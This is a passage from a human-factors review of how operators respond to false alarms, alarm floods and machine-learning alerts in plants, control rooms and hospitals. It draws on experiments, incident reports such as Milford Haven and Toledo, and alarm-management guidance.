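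The researchers measured skill by d′, which expresses how well a judge separates faulty from intact products wherever the threshold lies. The students scored 1.8 on their own, between the good aid at 2.6 and the poor one at 1.05. The best policy was therefore to follow the good aid and disregard the poor one. Neither group did so:

| Aid | Aid alone | Student alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
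|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Poor | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students did not perform significantly better with the good aid than without it. When they were told after each decision whether they had been right, they performed almost as well as the aid itself. The poor aid made students perform worse with or without feedback.

Students' self-confidence did not predict how they used the aid. Their trust in it, which they rated after training, correlated modestly with reliance (0.31) but not with compliance. Feedback changed how they used the aid but not their trust ratings. Wiczorek and Meyer now doubt that people compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves. They suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling that they should take some of its advice even when it is poor and contribute something themselves even when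 it is good. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports similar inefficiency with an even better aid (a d′ of 3), which people used much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgments.

Plant analysts rarely get feedback after every decision. An analyst who closes an alert on a bearing may not learn whether that was right until the next overhaul, if at all. On this evidence, an analyst without that feedback would make poor use of even a good detector.

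### When people can check an alarm

The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the most useful for a plant, because they varied both precision and the opportunity to check. The 256 participants, mostly students, ran a simulated chemical plant. Every ten seconds or so a container arrived and a detector showed a red or green light. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. The detector always caught 80% of faulty containers and falsely flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied precision from 10% to 90% by changing only the share of containers that were faulty.

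In the first experiment, participants could not check the product. In the second, they could open a picture that showed its true state. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the sums. The third experiment nearly doubled the checking time, to 14 seconds. The fourth returned to the simpler check but added another task, replacing coolant through a fixed sequence of valves. The table shows the usual response to a red light.

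| Precision | No check possible | Check available | Check available, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored most | Checked | Ignored most |
| 30% | Ignored most | Checked | Checked |
| 50% | Answered about half | Checked | Checked |
| 70% | Answered nearly all | Checked | Obeyed without checking |
| 90% | Answered nearly all | Obeyed without checking | Obeyed without checking |

Of the 35 people who could not check their alarms and whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Nobody who could check ignored that many, even at 10% precision. Doubling the time a check took made little difference, with three of the 60 participants ignoring more than 80% of their alarms. Adding an extra task mattered more and brought back the cry-wolf effect, even though people could still check. At 10% precision, 3 of 12 people with the extra task ignored more than 90%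 of their alarms.

Manzey and colleagues say the heavy checking at 10% precision may have been excessive and wasted effort. Judging by their figures, participants seem to have lost very little by it. People in the three groups with the lowest precision completed about 14 fewer orders per session than comparable participants who could not check, a loss of 21 points. At 10% precision, a session had about 42 alarms, four of them true. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so checking every alarm instead of ignoring them all gained about 17 points, nearly offsetting that loss. At 30% precision, it gained about 56 points.

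People checked almost every alarm when precision was 10%, but obeyed most alarms without checking when it was 90%. The points do not explain this difference, because ignoring an alarm at 10% precision had the same risk of error as obeying one at 90%, and both errors carried the same penalty. People seem to have regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm, perhaps because they had been asked to imagine a chemical plant. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a general bias towards doing what an aid recommends.

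Drivers can check a warning with just a glance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) note that many experiments have found lower compliance after false alarms, but several simulator studies found that drivers still braked sooner with warnings that had a false alarm rate above 20% than without warnings. In their own experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips and indicated which side a hazard was on. Beeps sped up their responses even when badly timed, including when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Beeps that came half a second early sped up responses the most but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Every clip contained a hazard, so the experiment tested mistimed warnings but not false alarms.

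### Three explanations of the cry-wolf effect

One explanation is that each false alarm takes operators' attention and makes them believe the next one less, until they hear the alarm as background noise and ignore it without deciding to. Because this effect builds up with experience, their responses should recover slowly when precision improves, and perhaps never completely.

Operators may instead have good reason to ignore alarms. If nine alarms in ten are false and answering one takes time from other work, ignoring them can be the right choice for the operator. In that case, raising the share of alarms that are correct should not change an operator's responses until answering becomes worth the time, at which point the operator should respond much more often.

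A third possibility is that the response depends mainly on how easily the person can check an alarm. When checking is easy, people look into alarms even when most are false. If a larger share of the alarms were real, people should start obeying them without checking, but they may catch hardly any more faults than before.

The experiments on the simulated plant are hard to reconcile with the wear-and-tear account. At 10% precision, participants heard roughly 38 false alarms for every 100 containers, whether or not they could check the alarms. Those who couldn't check ignored most alarms, while those who could looked into almost all of them. But the sessions lasted under half an hour, and years of false alarms in a control room might still wear operators down.

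Sensible discounting explains the responses better. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so answering an alarm without a check paid off only when more than half of the alarms were true, and responses did jump between 50% and 70% precision. But discounting doesn't explain everyone's behavior. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, another 16 answered some alarms and ignored others, as the students in the 1995 experiment had done, which gains nothing when the alarms are indistinguishable.

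The evidence on checking is the strongest of the three. When the simple check was available and there was no extra task, decisions after an alarm were right 98% of the time at 10% precision but only 82% of the time at 70%. People did better with the less precise alarms because they checked them. Schuler's meta-analysis also found that people check less as precision rises. The gauge experiment shows the limits of checking. Its students could always check, but checking required mental arithmetic while the cursor drifted away. They were slow to answer true alarms and still accepted about a third of the false ones.

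Discounting and checking fit together if checking has a price of its own. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, M the cost of a missed fault, A the cost of acting on a false alarm without checking, and c the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. Ignoring the alarm costs pM on average, obeying it costs (1 − p)A, and checking costs c. Checking is therefore the cheapest choice when

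c/M < p < 1 − c/A

If checking an alert on the feed pump takes £200 of an engineer's time, a missed fault costs £250,000 and stopping a healthy pump costs £20,000 (an invented figure), checking is best at any precision between 0.08% and 99%. If the operator is also dealing with a disturbance, and the work left undone during a check is worth £10,000, checking is best only between 4% and 50%. The operator does better to ignore the alert below 4% and to obey it above 50%. Participants returned to this pattern when they got the extra task. On these figures, a busy operator would ignore a detector with 2% precision.

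The plant and the operator may also weigh missed faults against checks differently, because the plant bears the loss from a missed fault while the operator has to interrupt other work to check an alert. Ignoring alerts at 2% precision can therefore be reasonable for the operator but bad for the plant. Where no check is possible and a missed fault would do serious harm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines require of pilots for collision warnings.

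These experiments tested each level of precision on a different group of people, so they cannot show how long one person takes to recover after a detector improves. Wearing down and discounting differ most in that recovery time.

### Air traffic controllers and nurses

Radar software warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Like plant alarms, these conflict alerts demand immediate attention. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks for 497 conflict alerts at five US centres in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at centres with a higher false alert rate did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, and aircraft there did not come closer than the rules allow more often. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

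An earlier field study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), matched 607 conflict alerts to voice recordings after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. At the en-route centres, 62% of conflict alerts got no response, and none of those unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so brief that the problem must have been solved already or gone away by itself. Anyone who counted only responses made after the alert would have concluded that controllers were ignoring the alerts.

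Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, much higher than 47%. The two figures are compatible because an alert can correctly predict a conflict that the controller is already resolving. However, the studies may not be independent, because both drew on five en-route centres and Wickens advised on the earlier one.

The result is good evidence that false alarms don't always lead people to ignore alerts. It supports the checking explanation, since controllers already watch the aircraft on their screens. But a comparison of five centres could easily miss a moderate effect, and would miss any effect equally strong at all of them. Also, about half the alerts were true, a far higher share than plant operators can expect when faults are rare.

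Hospital monitors are closer to plant detectors in this respect. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives figures of up to 152 alarms per child per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important. Researchers at a children's hospital looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted how many alarms needing no action the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. Nurses took longer to respond the more of these there had been.

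Either wearing down or discounting could explain that result. The count was for the same patient, so a nurse may have learned that this child keeps kicking off the sensor. A later study of 100 patients, reported by HealthDay, suggests that nurses do make such judgements. About half of one percent of the more than 11,000 alarms needed action. The median response time was 12 minutes when family members were with the child and 6 minutes when they were not, presumably because a parent would call for help. Christopher Bonafide, the lead author, told HealthDay that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. Nurses also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift, which looks more like fatigue than judgement.

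Delays put none of the 100 patients at risk. This is weak reassurance because there were only about 55 important alarms, and zero harmful delays in 55 is consistent with a true rate of around 5%.

Alerts from a plant's models have similar precision to the nurses' alarms. Whether staff respond to them as controllers do depends on what they can see. An operator who already has the bearing's temperature trend on the screen can judge an alert at a glance, as a controller can. An analyst who has to request data from a site and wait for an answer spends much more time and effort on each check.

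### Complacency

The opposite error is to depend too much on automation because it is rarely wrong. Researchers call it complacency when people stop monitoring a system that has long worked well and then fail to notice when it doesn't. Schuler cites the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of automation misuse. The ship's satellite navigation had lost its signal more than a day earlier, but the officers kept trusting the position it plotted.

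A detector of rare faults encourages the same person to ignore its alerts and to trust its silence too much. In the company with 10,000 models, most alerts are wrong, but when a model raises no alert, the machine has no fault about 99.998% of the time. An analyst who spot-checked silent machines at random would examine nearly 50,000 of them for each missed fault found. No one would keep that up or should be asked to. Yet the models miss a fault every five days on average, so the company will regularly have a fault that nobody is looking for.

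People are quite sensitive to missed faults when they learn of them, but when busy they stop checking green lights, which signal no fault, before they stop checking red ones. In the simulated plant, participants who could run a check and had no extra task never checked a green light when green lights were right 98% of the time. When green lights were right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of them. With the extra task, the same change raised checking only to about 9%. Making the check longer also reduced checks of green lights more than checks of red ones.

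Plant staff also have difficulty noticing misses, because a miss triggers no alert. The participants had experienced the detector's misses in training, and the researchers then told them exactly how many to expect. But a plant operator usually discovers a miss only when the machine fails, and may go years without seeing one. The detector can also give no alert because a sensor has stopped sending data, and a screen that shows only alerts looks the same in both cases.

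People can become complacent about alarms as precision improves. When 90% of alarms were correct, most people obeyed most of them without checking, and so reworked good containers. Plant operators might similarly shut down a healthy machine because the software has nearly always been right. Whether skipping the check is complacent or sensible depends on how long the check takes and how much a needless shutdown costs. If opening a trend takes a minute and a needless shutdown costs £20,000, it is worth checking even when 90% of alerts are correct.

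### From students to plant operators

Nearly all the experiments used students. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that operators have far more training and experience with their automation, but expect the basic mechanisms to be the same. That is plausible for the direction of the effects, because every group studied responded to how often alarms were right, how hard they were to check and what else needed doing.

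The numbers are much less likely to carry over to real plants. Participants in the simulated plant made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes, with five seconds for each, and knew the detector's true error rates. An analyst with a machine learning alert has hours or days, sees few real faults and may not know the model's precision. Faults were also common in the laboratory, occurring in half of the trials in the gauge experiment. A student who ignored an alarm risked losing a few cents, while an operator has to follow site rules, answer to colleagues and face an inquiry if something breaks.

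Experience can also change how people respond. In the hospital study, nurses in their first year responded faster than more experienced nurses. If the same is true in plants, studies that test students may overstate how responsive operators are. However, the experienced nurses may have been slower because they were better at telling which alarms could wait. Only one of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed tested certified air traffic controllers. In that study, an aid that was right 67% of the time barely helped the controllers, and one that was right 75% of the time helped them moderately.

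The largest gap is in precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The lowest precision tested was 10% in the simulated plant and 25% in the 1995 experiments. Of the studies above, only the hospital studies observed people whose alarms were correct 2% of the time or less.

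## How many alarms an operator can handle

In most experiments on false alarms, people receive one alarm at a time. In a plant upset, hundreds can arrive within minutes, and an operator may not have time to answer a true alarm, even one they trust. Higher precision would not solve this, because correct alarms also take time to read and act on.

### How one upset sets off hundreds of alarms

Engineers usually set alarm limits for a plant running steadily at full load. American nuclear plants aim for a "dark board", with no alarm lit while everything works normally at full power, according to *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a study by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. When the reactor and turbine trip, much of the plant leaves that condition at the same time, so alarms come on even for equipment that is working as it should.

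Linked equipment adds to the number of alarms. When a pump stops, the pressure downstream falls and sets off a low-pressure alarm, and a standby pump may start and set off another. Duplicate sensors and graded limits add more. A tank with three level sensors, each with limits for low, very low and extremely low, can raise nine alarms about one falling level.

Some alarms also repeat, coming on and clearing as a reading moves back and forth across its limit. In a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube, EPRI counted 456 times that an alarm came on or cleared. Two low-flow alarms accounted for about 300 of them.

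Logs from real trips show similar numbers. At one plant, operators tripped the reactor by hand from full power because of a coolant pump problem. Within about twelve minutes, 124 of the 445 alarms on the control room panels had come on, and the log recorded 316 events. At another plant, a transformer failure that cut outside power produced 1,364 events. Neither figure includes the alarms on the plant computer.

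### The recommended rates

Alarm guides give separate limits for steady running and for upsets. The table shows the figures that Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* quotes from EEMUA's first edition (1999) and from ISA-18.2.

| Situation | EEMUA | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, per ten minutes | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
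| Upset, per ten minutes | Under 10 is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms reach one operator in ten minutes. It ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, according to guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). A flood that falls from 40 alarms in ten minutes to seven has therefore not ended.

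Average alarm rates are a poor measure of floods, because a single flood of 300 alarms raises a 30-day average by only 0.07 alarms per ten minutes. A survey of 37 consoles by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, found a monthly average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal running, only slightly above the recommended rate. An HSE study found an average of five alarms per ten minutes, but monthly peaks averaged 31 to 50 at 95% of its consoles.

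### The pipeline experiments

Plants had used these limits for about a decade before the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test them. In the first experiment, students ran a simulated pipeline in ten-minute sessions with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms. They handled alarms equally fast with up to 10 per session, but significantly more slowly with 20. They slowed less when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival.

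*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Harvey, Uhack and Bégat, 2015) also reports that performance differed at 20 alarms, and recommends no more than one alarm a minute. This recommendation is cautious, because the students faced no rate between 10 and 20 and their limit could lie anywhere in that range.

The second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011), put 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators through six one-hour scenarios at higher rates of 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. The operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, according to Chemical Processing. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a queue began to form. The operators still answered high and medium priority alarms about as fast as at lower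 rates, by spending less time on the low priority ones.

These times explain the queue. Fifteen alarms at 19 seconds each take 285 seconds, a little under half of every ten minutes. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each take 780 seconds, which is more than the 600 available. If the operator is working for the full 26 seconds on each alarm, they clear about 23 alarms every ten minutes while 30 arrive, so the backlog grows by about seven.

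The experiment sets an upper limit on how many alarms an operator can handle, because its operators had nothing else to do. At 19 seconds each, ten alarms in ten minutes, the usual threshold for a flood, would take up about a third of an operator's time. In the remaining time, the operator must also control the process and talk to colleagues on site. The guides' limits are therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that ten is the right number, and the right number can't be the same for every console.

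The professionals also had few high-priority alarms, only 5% of the total, as the guides recommend. At the highest alarm rate, that comes to 1.5 in ten minutes. A third of the students' alarms were high priority, so they got more than three in ten minutes when the total was 10. A plant that gives most of its alarms high priority can't assume that its operators would manage 25 alarms in ten minutes.

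When the professionals did part of the students' test, they were no faster than the students at 10 alarms but about twice as fast at 20. A manager who watches only quiet shifts would therefore not see the benefit of experience.

### Ignoring an alarm and never reaching it

Two operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, according to the regulator's investigation report. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff spent about five hours trying to keep it running. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and overfilled the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, injuring 26 people.

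The 275 alarms came at a rate of one every 2.4 seconds. At 19 seconds each, the fastest average in the pipeline experiment, two operators could have dealt with about 70 of them. The other 205 or so would have gone unanswered even if every alarm had been correct and both operators had trusted them completely. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among several failings. The screens also gave no overview of the process, and staff kept trying to run a unit they should have shut down.

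Alarm floods on this scale still happen. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board reported that more than 3,700 alarms had gone off in the 12 hours before the fire (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). It found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded to critical ones late or wrongly. AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists, reports that alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes.

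An alarm without a response looks the same in the alarm log whether the operator ignored it or never read it. Operators ignore an alarm when they notice it but decide, perhaps after many false ones, that it isn't worth acting on. They may never read it during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than they can read them. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* (2015) describes critical alarms scrolling off the screen while less important ones fill it.

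Better precision or an easier check should help with alarms that operators ignore, but alarms that they never reach require a smaller load or faster handling. A plant can get some idea of which problem it has by comparing quiet and busy periods. If operators answer an alarm promptly on quiet days but leave it unanswered during alarm floods, load is the more likely cause. If they leave it unanswered on quiet days too, they have probably stopped trusting it.

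Acknowledgements are poor evidence that anyone has read an alarm. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes. A single button silenced all the sounds and stopped all the lights flashing, so a log of button presses would have shown a prompt response to every alarm, even if nobody had read them.

### How nuclear crews cope

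EPRI describes nuclear crews who have learned to recognise the usual pattern of alarms in a normal trip. They largely ignore the alarms in the first minutes and follow emergency procedures that work with or without them. Somebody goes through the alarm list later, when fewer alarms are coming in.

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns (2000) watched operators at two nuclear plants for *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*. Even in normal operation, the operators had more trouble picking out what mattered from a noisy background than spotting a faint change in a quiet one. They adapted their displays to make important information stand out and to reduce meaningless changes. They also used their knowledge of current tests and maintenance to tell expected alarms from unexpected ones. An alarm system doesn't usually have this information, so it presents an alarm from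 a planned test the same way as one from a fault.

Operators adapt so well that it is hard to show that fewer alarms improve their performance. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, published in 2000, tested six two-person crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland on a full simulator in Norway. Each crew completed 16 scenarios, half of them complex. The study compared an unfiltered alarm system with two levels of filtering. The first level removed about 50% of the alarms, such as status messages and brief flickers, and the second removed about 75% by also dropping redundant alarms.

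Every crew detected and handled every disturbance, and filtering made little difference to the plant, the crews' performance or their grasp of the situation. But ten of the 12 operators liked the 75% cut in alarms best, and all 12 liked the unfiltered system least.

The researchers think the effect really was small, because all the alarm systems were well designed and the crews had good process displays to turn to when the alarm list filled up. One operator said that once he knew what the disturbance was, he stopped using the alarm system. Their explanation is credible, but six crews are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and a plant with poorer displays might gain more.

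Filtering may matter most when a second, unrelated fault occurs during an upset and sets off what EPRI calls "maverick" alarms. In an earlier EPRI test, operators noticed significantly more of these alarms when the screen left out the alarms that normally follow a trip. Operators can handle the main event using procedures and process displays, but these may not alert them to an unrelated fault.

### Removing and suppressing alarms

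The obvious first step is to remove alarms that nobody needs. HSE expects every alarm to be useful and relevant to the operator, so a plant can review its alarms one by one and delete or change those that aren't. According to *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood*, such reviews usually lower the average alarm rate but do little to reduce floods, and can even make them worse. Reviewers set each alarm for full operation, so an alarm that is reasonable in that state may still go off needlessly in every upset.

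According to the CSB, the company that operates the Toledo refinery now tracks alarm floods daily and monthly. Staff review every case in which a console receives more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that are useful only some of the time. When the system recognises that a pump is off or the reactor has tripped, it hides the alarms that normally follow. EPRI tested a combination of four methods on alarm records from simulators at three plants. The combination hid alarms expected after a reactor trip or an emergency coolant injection, duplicates from parallel sensors, and milder alarms once a more severe one had come on. It also used a delay, typically five seconds, to stop alarms that flickered. The table gives the alarms still active at one plant several minutes into each event.

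| Simulated event | Active alarms, no suppression | Active alarms, all four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Manual trip | 48 | 5 |
| Steam pipe break inside containment | 119 | 32 |
| Small coolant leak | 108 | 33 |
| Large coolant leak | 122 | 63 |
| Loss of outside power | 113 | 76 |

Suppression removed 90% of the active alarms after a simple trip, which engineers had planned for, but only a third after a loss of outside power, for which they had written no rules. Writing rules for a whole plant takes experienced people a lot of time, and in 2003 EPRI put the starting cost at $200,000 to $300,000.

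Filtering by priority needs less knowledge of each event but makes more mistakes. EPRI describes a system that hid lower-priority alarms as more arrived, so that the list always fitted on one screen. Operators who reviewed the results wanted to keep about 30% of the hidden alarms and thought about half of the displayed ones could have been removed. The system also hid some of the maverick alarms, because a fault can have low priority for the plant in general and still be the only item in the list that the crew doesn't already know about.

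### What a wrong suppression costs

Suppressing an alarm means deciding in advance to ignore it whenever the plant is in a certain state, so the cost comparison for a single alarm applies here too. For the feed pump, ignoring an alert cost least only if the chance of a fault was below 1 in 1,250, or below 1 in 25 when the operator was busy with a disturbance. Because the operator's attention is worth more during an upset than in steady running, a plant can justify hiding more alarms then.

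A plant can seldom confirm from its records that an alarm meets either standard. To show that the alarm matters in fewer than 1 trip in 25, it would need records of about 75 trips in which the alarm came on but did not matter. So engineers have to reason from how the equipment works, and they will sometimes overlook a combination of faults.

A wrongly hidden alarm can also do more harm than one that never existed. If the crew knows that the plant has a low-flow alarm and doesn't see it, they conclude that the flow is fine. In an example from EPRI, the system turns off the "low level" panel light when the "very low level" light comes on, and an operator who glances at the first light may think that the level is normal.

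Even expected alarms carry information. One operator in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study said that after a reactor trip, operators use them to check that valves have closed and pumps have stopped as they should. If the system hides all of these alarms, nobody will notice when one fails to appear.

For these reasons, the operators in both studies wanted hidden alarms put in a separate list they could open. Ten of the 12 Loviisa operators preferred this to having the less important alarms permanently on a second screen, where they might distract someone or be mistaken for the main list. But a separate list reduces the harm from wrongly hiding an alarm only if somebody opens it in time, and the same operators were reluctant to scroll through pages of alarms and mostly stopped doing so when they were busy.

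### Better displays

Another approach keeps all the alarms but makes them easier to read. *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) compared a conventional alarm list with a display that shows alarms as icons along a timeline, using 24 certified operators in simulated alarm floods. Operators who used the new display and followed a set response strategy responded to more process events and gave fewer false responses than operators who used the list.

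The strategy was to pick one area of equipment, view only its alarms, look for a pattern and move on to the next. Because the gain came from the display and strategy together, the comparison doesn't show what the display would do alone.

Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, by the same team, covers a trial in which 45 operators from the Sasol plants at Secunda, South Africa, used the list, the time line and a third display organised by equipment. The simulated floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, but only about 30 were different, so most were repeats. Operators who used the strategy more did better with all three displays, and the difference was larger with the time line than with the list. This is a correlation, and stronger operators may have been more likely to adopt the strategy.

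Many of the 45 operators went back to their old habits, although they had just had two hours of training. They left the list unfiltered and ignored the overview, so all three displays worked in much the same way. The training had included no feedback on results, and some operators believed they were doing better without the strategy because they noticed fewer alarms and didn't know what they had missed. A plant that asks its operators whether a new display helps could easily get the wrong answer.

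### Fewer alarms or fewer tasks

During an upset, operators have to act on the process as well as read alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes an experiment that varied both kinds of work. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant faced a simulated trip of a refrigeration compressor. They had to find a valve that stayed open during the shutdown while the screen showed it as closed, much like the misleading valve at Milford Haven.

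Each operator went through four versions of a routine shutdown. The alarm system produced either about 250 alarms or, when it suppressed alarms according to the plant's state, about five. The operator had to make either about 120 control moves or about eight, with software carrying out the rest. The researchers measured workload with a questionnaire and added up the gas flared between the first alarm and the moment the operator found the faulty valve.

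Both remedies significantly reduced operators' reported workload. Automating the moves also reduced flaring, but cutting the alarms from 250 to five left it about the same. The article concludes that both remedies improve system performance, but its flaring results support this only for automating the moves.

The count of flared gas stopped when the operator found the valve, so the result suggests that a nearly empty alarm list did not help much in finding it, possibly because none of the remaining alarms pointed to the valve. Operators were also used to the automation, which the site had run for years, while the five-alarm system was new to them. They knew in advance that some valve would fail, so the experiment can't show whether a flood of alarms would have kept them from suspecting a faulty valve.

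### Learned models that pick out unexpected alarms

Machine learning could do some of the work of writing suppression rules. *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen, 2020) trains a neural network on 20 runs of a reactor simulator. The network is a normal behaviour model that predicts alarms instead of sensor readings. It uses about ten seconds of readings on 655 process signals to predict which of 751 alarms should be on. The software subtracts this prediction from each alarm's actual state (1 for on, 0 for off) and treats the alarm as unexpected if the difference exceeds 0.8.

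In the most successful test, a small coolant leak caused a reactor trip and 105 alarms. The model marked 36 as unexpected, including only seven of the first 50, and the researchers judged that those seven showed the cause. In a normal shutdown that ended with 40 alarms, all of them expected, the model wrongly marked six as unexpected. In an early test run, it recognised only 42 of 80 expected alarms.

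Those errors waste operators' attention, but hiding the alarm for a real fault would be worse. The researchers report that the model did not hide the alarm for any of the faults they introduced. They describe four such faults, which are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 50%.

Two former licensed operators reviewed the work and found it promising but too thinly documented to judge. After a steam pipe break, the screen showed 89 alarms, and the model had marked 46 of the new ones as unexpected. One reviewer pointed out that a valve closing because of the break is also abnormal but doesn't help to find the cause. The model had learned only to identify unexpected alarms, which is easier than identifying important ones. In the coolant leak, the reviewer would already have been watching the falling pressure and would have tripped the reactor by hand.

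The reviewers also suggested putting the model's selection on a separate screen and leaving the normal alarm display as it is. This keeps the model from hiding an alarm the operator needs, but the main screen still shows just as many alarms, and the operator has one more screen to look at.

### Adding a machine learning alarm to a busy console

A plant that counts only how often a new alarm will go off can underestimate the work it adds. Suppose a console gets two conventional alarms every ten minutes and the operator spends 20 seconds on each. Over a 12-hour shift, that is 144 alarms and 48 minutes of work. A model that raises six alerts per shift would increase the number of alarms by about 4%. But if the operator has to look through trends for ten minutes after each alert, the six alerts would take an hour, more than all the existing alarms combined.

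The model may also raise most of its alerts during an upset, when operators can least handle them. If it was trained on steady running, a trip will push many readings outside the range of its training data. Forty models that each raise one alert in the first ten minutes would cause an alarm flood even without any conventional alarms. Engineers can test for this before installation by running the models on recordings of past upsets and adding the resulting alerts to the alarm log for the same minutes.

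A plant should add up the minutes of work from every alarm system on the operator's console, including the new alarm, and from the operator's other duties. It should do this once for an ordinary shift and once for the worst ten minutes of a past upset. In the upset, the limit of ten alarms applies to all the systems together. If the total is more than the operator can handle, the plant should first take other work off the console, hold the new alerts until the upset is over, or send them to an analyst.

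## Who should receive machine learning alerts

An alert can be worth checking for one person but not for another, because the cost of the check depends on who does it. In the earlier feed pump example, a 2% chance of a fault justified spending £200 of an engineer's time, but not interrupting an operator during a disturbance, at a cost of £10,000. A plant can send its alerts straight to the control room, to its own engineers or to a monitoring centre, which is often far from the plant. Analysts at the centre review alerts from many units and contact the plant only about those they think are real.

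| Route | Who deals with false alerts | Time to check | What the plant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | Operators, between other tasks | Minutes | Every alert |
| Plant engineers | Engineers, alongside their other work | Hours or days | Every alert, or a ranked selection |
| Monitoring centre | Analysts whose main job is monitoring | Minutes for most alerts, sometimes after days in a queue | Calls, e-mails and reports about a small share of alerts |

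### The control room

Operators get the alert immediately, and they often have information that the software lacks. If a standby pump is running for a test, the operator who started it can dismiss the alert at once, while an analyst in another city has to find out about the test first. The operator can also send a colleague to look at the machine.

But operators have to fit the check around their other work, and searching for faint changes isn't normally part of their job. *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants* (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2021) explains that nuclear operators respond to alarms triggered at set thresholds and do not look for subtle anomalies in the data. Plants often share that search with a monitoring centre.

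Sending alerts directly to the operator makes most sense for faults that develop within minutes, when nobody else could warn the operator in time. A plant also most needs a conventional alarm with a defined response for these faults, so a model's alert should seldom be the operator's only warning.

Some companies don't fully separate the control room from the monitoring centre. In Power Magazine's *An Inside Look at Digital Transformation*, GE manager Justin Eggart describes an analyst in Atlanta who gets an alert about a power plant in Indonesia and passes it to a specialist. Staff at the plant receive the same alert and can follow the diagnosis live. They don't have to check the alerts themselves, but they still see the ones that come to nothing. Siemens Energy goes further at Leipheim in Bavaria, where its staff in Erlangen run a gas-fired plant remotely, according to Power Magazine's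 *How Remote Operations Centers Are Reshaping Power Plant Operations*. An analyst in Erlangen doesn't have to persuade another company's control room to act, but a remote operator can't walk over to the turbine and listen to it.

### The plant's own engineers

Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, began a project in 2017 with the engineering supplier Curtiss-Wright to build an anomaly detector for its own staff. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a neural network predicts sensor readings, and the software groups related anomalies and shows them on a dashboard. Engineering and operations staff mark each group as Acknowledge, Watch, Condition Report or Ignore. A condition report formally records a problem that the plant then has to resolve.

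Palo Verde wanted fewer false alerts and better use of its experts' time. With older software, experts had to choose the sensors and training data for each model, and good models were limited to 20 to 30 sensors to keep them manageable. Experts do less of the model building with the new software, so they have more time to review alerts. When an engineer marks an anomaly as no concern, the software becomes less sensitive to that pattern in those sensors. This should reduce repeated false alerts, but if the engineer wrongly dismisses early signs of a fault, a later alert about that fault also becomes less likely.

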